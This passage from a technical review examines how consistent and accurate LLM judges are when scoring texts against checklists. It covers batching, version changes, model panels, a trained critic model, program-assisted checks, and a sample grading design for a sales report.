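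Several commercial judges were especially sensitive when judging constraints that require a response to stay faithful to its source. This matters for long reports, which often have to follow a source closely. Most judges' verdicts changed most often across repeated runs when an instruction had only two constraints, and longer lists of constraints did not make judges less consistent.

When a new prompt or response changed whether a verdict was correct, usually 40% to 60% of the changes were corrections and the rest were new errors. Many of the changes would therefore cancel out in an average over hundreds of texts, but they would still matter to someone deciding whether a single report meets its requirements.

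### Other items in the same request

Judges often check several items per request to save money, so the verdict on one item can depend on the others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had small open models grade 2,000 items per task, one at a time or in random groups of 25. In one example, a student correctly answered that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. The judge marked the answer correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two groups and correct in a third.

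Moving items to new random groups changed 11% to 22% of decisions on student answers and harmful comments for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for models with 14 to 32 billion. For the smaller models, rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed far fewer decisions. On star ratings for reviews, where the right answer was usually clear, regrouping changed less than 4% of decisions.

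Grading items in groups rather than alone changed the smaller models' AUROC by at most 0.033, so this measure of accuracy barely revealed the inconsistent verdicts. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate two classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The differences in verdicts were not purely random, since the most common verdict over 15 random groups still disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of decisions.

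These items were separate texts, whereas the items on a checklist all concern the same text, so the rates may not apply to checklists. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested items about the same text. Judging them together lowered agreement between repeated runs in seven of eight settings and made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient. On long research reports, however, Peng and colleagues found only small and mixed changes in accuracy. The *LongWeave* judge also receives items in batches, so its scores could depend partly on which items share a request.

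### Answers in the wrong format

A judge can also reach the same verdict as before but return it in a form that the grading program can't read. For Llama 3.2 3B, changing the prompt altered 10.5% of the readable verdicts. When Lee and colleagues also counted unreadable answers as changes, the rate rose to 27.6%, which implies that about 19% of the verdicts were unreadable. For most of the commercial judges, the two rates differed by less than one percentage point.

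Even strong models can write verdicts that a program can't read. In an early test by Ayyagari, this happened with about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts. The main experiment therefore used a setting that forces the judge to return one of the allowed answers.

The rule for handling unreadable verdicts can affect a judge's measured accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Some debates appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Because the researchers hadn't saved the judges' raw responses, they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from replacing these default votes.

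### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge that passes every text is perfectly consistent, whatever the prompt or temperature, but never finds a violation. High consistency therefore doesn't prove that a judge's verdicts depend on the text.

If each constraint has one right verdict, at least one of two runs that disagree must be wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. This gives a minimum error rate of about 9% for Llama 3.2 3B and 2% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Both models were actually wrong on about 23% of the constraints at temperature 0, so repeated runs would have revealed only a small part of GPT-5.2's errors.

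Essay scores can also be consistent but inaccurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a single run of Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fairly reproducible scores. Yet on a scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Sonnet's averaged 189 points below it. Averaging more runs would make each model's scores steadier, but it would not bring the two models' scores closer together.

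### Six judges on the same task

Xiao and colleagues had *LongWeave*'s main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and five alternative judges grade the same texts by Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives all six judges' scores.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixing | 51.64 | 45.20 | 40.96 | 46.76 | 3.53 | 0.76 |
| Biography | 59.86 | 59.87 | 60.13 | 60.66 | 58.01 | 57.88 |
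| Sales report | 13.52 | 13.60 | 11.70 | 13.93 | 13.70 | 21.71 |
| News writing | 19.95 | 10.40 | 28.88 | 20.29 | 10.39 | 10.67 |
| Total | 31.75 | 30.14 | 31.27 | 30.56 | 23.27 | 24.04 |

As evidence of stability, the paper reports that the total scores from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini have a variance of 0.45, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. But the same judges' news scores have a variance of about 57, or a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

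The total hides this difference because it averages seven tasks. Programs alone grade three of them, so changing the judge can't affect those scores. A change in one of the other four moves the total by only a seventh as much, so the 18.5-point gap between o3-mini's and GPT-4o's news scores changes the total by only 2.6 points.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the total score. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o raises the news score by 8.9 points but lowers the code score by 10.7 and the sales score by 1.8. The total falls by only half a point.

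Even the variance of 0.45 is probably too low. The three program-graded scores should be the same whichever judge grades the other tasks, but the printed totals imply that they add up to about 77 points with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, 72 with the main judge and 82 with o3-mini. If they also added up to 77 with o3-mini, its total would be about 29.5 instead of the printed 30.14, and the variance would roughly double.

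The calculation also leaves out the smaller Qwen judges, whose totals are much lower. Their code scores are close to zero, even though the judge only decides whether the answer is a relevant and complete attempt to fix the code. Programs check the code's style and whether it runs. These judges may have rejected almost everything or returned unreadable verdicts, but the paper gives no reason.

Qwen2.5-14B gave sales reports a score of 21.71, compared with 11.70 to 13.93 from the other five judges, but it gave news articles only about half the main judge's score. No single correction for strictness could therefore bring its scores into line on both tasks.

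Changing the judge can affect a score as much as changing the model that wrote the text. In the main results, where Qwen2.5-72B is the judge, the models' news scores range from 11.76 to 31.76. Llama 3.1 8B's score covers almost the same range when only the judge changes. GPT-4o gives it 28.88, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B gives GPT-4o's own news articles (28.96), while o3-mini gives it a lower score than any in the main results.

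Comparing news scores from studies that used different judges is therefore unreliable. Biography scores are much safer to compare, because they vary by less than 3 points across the six judges.

The table can't show whether a new judge would change the ranking of models, because the judges graded only one writer. In *ComplexIF*, changing the judge hardly affected the ranking, but Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Some of that disagreement may come from answers that a length limit had cut short.

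### New versions of the same judge

Researchers who keep the same judge family may still change judges when the developer releases a new version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They compared each version's average score and its top 30% of proposals. Rescoring the proposals with the same version also changed some of the top 30%, so the last column gives the additional change caused by the new version.

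| Change of version | Average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% replaced | Beyond the effect of a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.6 27B | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 lower (possibly chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's scores changed little on average, but the new version was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43. Because these changes go in opposite directions, adding a constant to every score would not correct them.

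Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which makes its scores useless for choosing among them. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when it listed defects instead of giving a score, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. This suggests that a checklist of yes-or-no items could remain useful even when a judge's overall scores don't separate good texts from bad ones, but Zhang and Yang didn't test such items.

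Before switching versions, researchers are advised to test the new judge on a fixed set of texts, which takes about 200 requests. If the new judge gives nearly every text the same score, they shouldn't use it. If the ranking of the texts changes more than it would in a rerun, they should either keep the old judge or regrade everything with the new one. They should adjust the scores only if the overall level has shifted and the ranking has not.

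Version changes also had large effects on essay scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, five version changes moved average scores by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000, raising them in two cases and lowering them in three. The largest shift was a drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so a school that switched between them could have seen its students' average score fall by 133 points when their writing was no worse. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

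A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared releases of the MiniMax model on four datasets with human labels and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next.

Continuing to use an old model version avoids these shifts only while that version remains available. During the essay study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, and Ayyagari lost access to an older Gemini model the same way.

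### What to fix and disclose

Researchers who compare several writers should keep the judge and all its settings the same throughout. For others to reproduce or interpret the scores, a published study should give not only the judge's exact version and prompt but also:

- the dates of grading
- the order of the items and possible answers
- the temperature and the reasoning setting
- the number of runs and the share of verdicts that changed between them
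- the number of items in each request and how the researchers grouped them
- the share of unreadable answers and the rule for handling them

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. The number of runs matters when comparing how often verdicts change. In *MCJudgeBench*, the share of constraints whose verdict changed at all over five runs was about twice the rate at which two runs disagreed. For judges that check several items per request, Xie and Alanwar recommend also reporting how well the verdicts agree with those given when each item is checked alone.

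Xiao and colleagues name the judge, print its prompts and give the batch sizes. They tested Qwen2.5-72B at a temperature of 0.7, but don't say whether they used the same setting when it was the judge. They also don't report how often individual verdicts changed between runs.

Qwen2.5-72B is an open model, so other researchers can still run it if its developer stops offering it. If a provider withdraws a judge that only it can run, they may have to use a replacement. Publishing the graded texts and the original verdicts would let them measure how much the replacement changes the scores.

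## What makes judges more reliable

Running a judge several times shows how often its verdicts change. Taking the majority verdict gives steadier results, but the repeated runs multiply the computation, and a majority can't correct a mistake that the judge makes on every run. Other options are to train a better judge, move some checks to a program, give the judge better evidence or send difficult items to a person.

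### Reasoning and repeated votes

Wen and colleagues tested extended reasoning and majority voting on two open models in *IF-RewardBench*. The models checked responses against a list of constraints. The table shows the tau-b correlation between the resulting rankings and the human labels.

| Set-up | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, one run | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Reasoning on, one run | 0.422 | 0.285 |
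| Reasoning on, majority of 3 | 0.460 | 0.298 |
| Reasoning on, majority of 5 | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| Reasoning on, majority of 7 | 0.484 | 0.298 |
| Reasoning on, majority of 9 | 0.480 | 0.294 |

Reasoning raised GLM-4.6's score more than twice as much as voting did. Five votes took five times the compute of a single run, and seven or nine votes raised the score no further. Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from any number of votes. Even with five votes, GLM-4.6 remained well below the 0.609 that Gemini 3 Pro reached in a single run, so using a better judge may help more than adding votes. But reasoning made Qwen3-32B less accurate on the long documents that Chen and colleagues collected.

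Taking a majority vote over repeated runs only reinforces the verdict that a judge usually gives. Suppose a report violates two constraints, and on each run the judge has a 70% chance of catching the first violation and a 30% chance of catching the second. One run catches one violation on average. A majority of five runs catches the first violation 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time, which is still one on average. Voting can't reveal a violation that the judge misses on every run.

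Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate between runs on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to be hard to judge. A correlation of 1 would mean that the votes on a pair are either all right or all wrong. The measured correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

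### Panels of different models

A panel of different models helps only if its members make different mistakes. The design effect for items from the same text also applies to judges. Dividing n judges by it, where r is the average correlation between their errors, gives an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

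The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 67.5% for the average one. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel can therefore help researchers who don't know which judge is best, but those with enough human labels to find out can usually do as well with that judge alone.

Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of judges' preferences.

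| Panel | Members' average accuracy | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three, three Gemini models and the five small ones | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the small models. The mixed panel's judges were the most independent, yet its majority was less accurate than that of the three leading models. On 300 comparisons about safety, however, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number of independent judges therefore can't show which panel will be most accurate.

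Votes on the same pair aren't independent evidence, just as items from one text aren't. On one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that counting ten judges' votes separately produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of resampled comparisons where a test based on pairs found none.

Two other studies found little benefit from panels. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, but used three times as many requests. Debates between judges never outperformed their strongest participant. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best member.

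These tests used short texts, and panels might help more with long reports, although length doesn't make the judges' errors more independent. Researchers should measure how correlated those errors are on their own items before paying for several models.

### A judge trained to use checklists

Training a specialised judge costs a lot at first but can make each later verdict cheaper. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters to check a whole list of constraints in one request. They proceeded in eight steps:

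1. They collected 55,000 complex instructions and two responses to each, drawn from 15 models.
2. DeepSeek-R1 split the instructions into checklists. The researchers used these to train a smaller model to write checklists, and a manual inspection of 1,000 samples found 97.5% of its lists entirely correct.
3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of each response. For every constraint, a critique contains a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict.
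4. Two other models checked that each explanation was correct and matched its verdict. The researchers discarded the 11.3% that failed.
5. For limits on length, a model copied out the relevant passages and a program counted them. DeepSeek-R1 then revised its critique to fit the count.
6. The researchers took the majority verdict on each constraint and dropped the constraint if agreement was below 75%. Among the explanations for the majority verdict, they kept the one most similar to the rest.
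7. They trained the judge to reproduce these critiques, using 60% of the data.
8. On the remaining 40%, the judge wrote ten critiques of each response. When a critique contained a wrong verdict, the researchers made a copy that corrected only that part, and trained the judge to prefer the corrected copy.

The last step, constraint-level preference training, compares two versions of a critique. If the critique has five verdicts and only the third is wrong, the versions differ only in the third part, so the judge can't learn from irrelevant differences in the other four. Leaving out this step lowered the average F1 by about 0.05. Ordinary preference training, which compares whole critiques, was worse than no preference training.

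The researchers tested the judges on four sets of instructions. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for met and violated constraints, followed by the violation F1 on each set. Every judge received the whole checklist in one request.

| Judge | Average F1 | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 0.866 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.855 | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.892 |
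| o4-mini | 0.849 | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.424 | 0.330 | 0.548 |

IF-CRITIC was trained from Qwen2.5-14B, and the training made it a far better judge than a general model five times its size from the same family. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small, and it did worse than both Gemini and o4-mini on Multi-IF, where programs supply the gold labels. A developer could check constraints like those in Multi-IF with programs instead of a judge.

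Building the judge took a lot of computation, since five critiques for each of 110,000 responses make 550,000 critiques before filtering. But when developers used the trained judge to train another model by reinforcement learning, each step took about a third as long as with QwQ-32B as the judge.

IF-CRITIC was also trained on other models' verdicts, so it could repeat their mistakes. A manual check of 353 verdicts that passed the filters found that 96% were correct. The test sets contain general instructions, so anyone planning to use this judge on long reports would still need to test it on such reports.

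In the same experiments, models that reason at length generally did better when given the whole list of items at once, and o4-mini's average F1 was 0.849 with the list and 0.832 with separate requests. Models without extended reasoning did better with a separate request for each item, which raised GPT-4.1's average F1 from 0.771 to 0.794. Pan and colleagues also found that separate requests helped, which fits this pattern because they tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B, neither of which reasons at length.

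### Dividing the work with a program

Counting by program contributed a lot to IF-CRITIC. Without step 5, its average F1 fell by about 0.05, more than after the removal of any other filter. The method combines a model that finds the relevant words with a program that counts them. Other rules need a different division of labour:

| Rule | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The report has at most 2,000 words | Counts the words | Not needed |
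| Each recommendation has at most 30 words | Counts the words in each recommendation | Finds the recommendations and copies them out |
| Numbers from one to nine are in words, except ages | Lists every numeral below 10 with its sentence | Decides which numerals are ages |
| The report explains technical terms to a general reader | Not needed | Finds the terms and decides whether the explanations are clear |

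The judge may overlook a recommendation, so a program should do the searching wherever it can, as it does for the numerals.

Someone also has to write these programs and test them on awkward cases, such as a full stop in "Inc." that looks like the end of a sentence.

### A judge compared with a lookup

A program can also look up facts in a record, such as a company's list of current product names. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026) shows how giving the record to the judge instead can go wrong.

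The study uses 48 pairs of internet standards in which a newer document replaced an older one. An answer cites the older document, and the judge has to detect that this document is out of date. The judge receives both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but no sentence saying that one replaced the other. To measure false alarms, the researchers also wrote correct answers, including 48 that cite an older document that a newer one updated but didn't replace.

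With a complete record, a plain lookup catches all 48 outdated citations by design. Three of the judges also caught all 48 with the record, and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. The record also reduced false alarms. From the texts alone, the judges each wrongly objected to 6 to 9 of the 48 updated documents. With the record, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 4 and the other judges to none.

The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 each method caught.

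| Method | Texts only | With damaged record | Record labelled unverified | Warning that record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Plain lookup | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore the catches the judges had lost. When the researchers removed a different random half, all four judges again caught fewer than they did from the texts alone. The false alarms also came back for the three judges that the warnings helped.

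When the researchers gave the judges a way to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations and the other judges used it for three or fewer. This may be because a judge reasonably relies on a record that nobody has described as incomplete, but the study couldn't establish the cause.

It may be better to keep the two checks separate. A program would consult the record, the judge would read the texts without it, and a problem found by either would count. The study didn't test this, but its results imply that, with the damaged record, the lookup would catch the 24 citations whose entries survived, and the judge would add those it caught from the texts alone.

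| Judge | Judge given the damaged record | Separate lookup and judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

The drawback would be the 6 to 9 false alarms on updated documents, which a person could review. Real gaps are also less random than the ones in this test, since records often lag behind recent changes. In addition, the judges saw only abstracts, not full documents.

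### Sources, quotations and shorter passages

A judge needs the source to check whether a report contradicts it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured this effect in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* with three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a set of labelled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.

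A judge may not need the whole source. When Kumar and colleagues supplied only the most relevant 11%, the judge kept 98% of its recall. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. Retrieval can therefore save money on long sources, but it needs to be tested separately.

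These results concern the source. Retrieving only parts of the report being judged is riskier, because the search may miss a required fact. A 2,000-word report easily fits into one request, so there is little reason to take that risk.

Asking the judge to quote its evidence makes verdicts easier to check, but may not make them more accurate. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had two judges compare 1,500 pairs of fairly short answers. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human preferences.

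| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain and decide | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| List criteria and exact evidence, then decide in the same request | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Write down the evidence, then decide in a new request from those notes alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Listing the evidence made no clear difference to agreement and increased Claude's output by about 46%. Deciding from the notes alone lowered agreement for both judges and more than tripled Claude's output. The notes can omit an important detail, which the judge can't recover without seeing the answers. Ruan and colleagues' CLEAR procedure has the same risk because it compares only extracts, although an extract about one specific fact probably loses less than notes about an answer's overall quality.

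In one test, Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required a citation for each complaint, which reduced false complaints by about 14%. A program can also check that a quoted passage appears in the report. This catches invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones.

The case for splitting a text into chunks is weaker. *Gavel* (2026) extracts checklist items from long legal files, either chunk by chunk or by having a model search separately for each of 26 items. That may be necessary for very long files, but extraction results don't show whether splitting improves a judge's verdicts.

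Splitting a text into chunks also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a fact is missing from the text, and the judge has a 3% chance of wrongly finding it in any one chunk. If the errors are independent, the judge will make that mistake at least once in ten chunks 26% of the time. It could also miss a contradiction between two chunks.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Human reviewers can focus on the items a judge is most likely to get wrong. Disagreement within a panel of judges is one sign of uncertainty. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

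If people reviewed those 681 pairs and corrected every mistake, they would remove about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. But they would have to read more than two-thirds of the items, and they would miss the remaining 29 errors, on which all nine judges agreed. Some of these may come from ambiguous sentences on which people disagree.

A single judge's confidence can also be used to select which items a person reviews. Kohli describes *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method by Jung and colleagues that accepts a verdict when the judge is confident enough and otherwise passes the item on. It uses a labelled sample to set the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts match human judgments at a chosen rate.

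Rao and Callison-Burch tested a similar arrangement with a second model in place of a person. Jev, the model that returns probabilities, judged every item first and passed uncertain ones to a language model. On seven of nine datasets, the combination matched the best language model's accuracy at less than half its cost. But its accuracy was never more than 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even when the threshold for passing items on was chosen in hindsight.

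The gain was small because the judges make so many of the same mistakes, and replacing the second judge with a more expensive model didn't fix this. A person is more likely than another model to notice a mistake that several models share, but only if they see the item. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of confident verdicts, and should record their own answers before seeing the judge's.

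### A design for a 2,000-word report

Suppose a company wants a 2,000-word report on its annual sales. The report must follow five style rules, include 30 facts and answer ten questions. A program can calculate eight of the answers from the sales records.

| Constraint | Items | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 to 2,100 words | 1 | Program |
| No words from a banned list | 1 | Program |
| No sentence over 30 words | 1 | Program |
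| Numbers from one to nine in words, except ages | 1 | Program lists the numerals; judge decides which are ages |
| Neutral tone | 1 | Judge with a rubric and examples; a person confirms |
| Required facts | 30 | Judge decides and quotes the passage; program checks the quotation |
| Questions with calculated answers | 8 | Judge copies every passage that gives an answer; program compares the numbers |
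| Questions about why sales changed | 2 | Judge with an expert's list of acceptable answers; a person confirms |

The programs run first. A judge that reasons at length then receives separate requests for the 30 facts, the ten questions, the numerals and the tone. Each request includes the whole report and the list of facts, reference answers or rubric it needs.

The judge runs five times, for a total of 20 requests. Each run puts the items in a different order so that an item's position doesn't influence all five votes in the same way. If money is short, three runs would probably keep much of the benefit.

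A person then reviews:

- the tone and the two questions about causes
- every item on which the five votes differ
- every quotation that the program can't find in the report
- every fact that the judge marks as missing although the program finds its main name or number in the text
- five random items from those that remain

If four items have split votes, one quotation fails and one supposedly missing fact is found, the person reviews 14 of the 45 items. Two people should review the tone separately.

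The checklist doesn't cover invented facts. To rule them out, the company would have to give a second judge the sales records and instruct it to check every claim in the report against them.

The studies tested these methods separately, so the company should try the whole design on a few dozen reports that people have already labelled. It can also use those labels to correct the average scores statistically and to find items where all five votes give the same wrong verdict. More votes won't fix those items, so the company should rewrite them, change the judge or have a person judge them.
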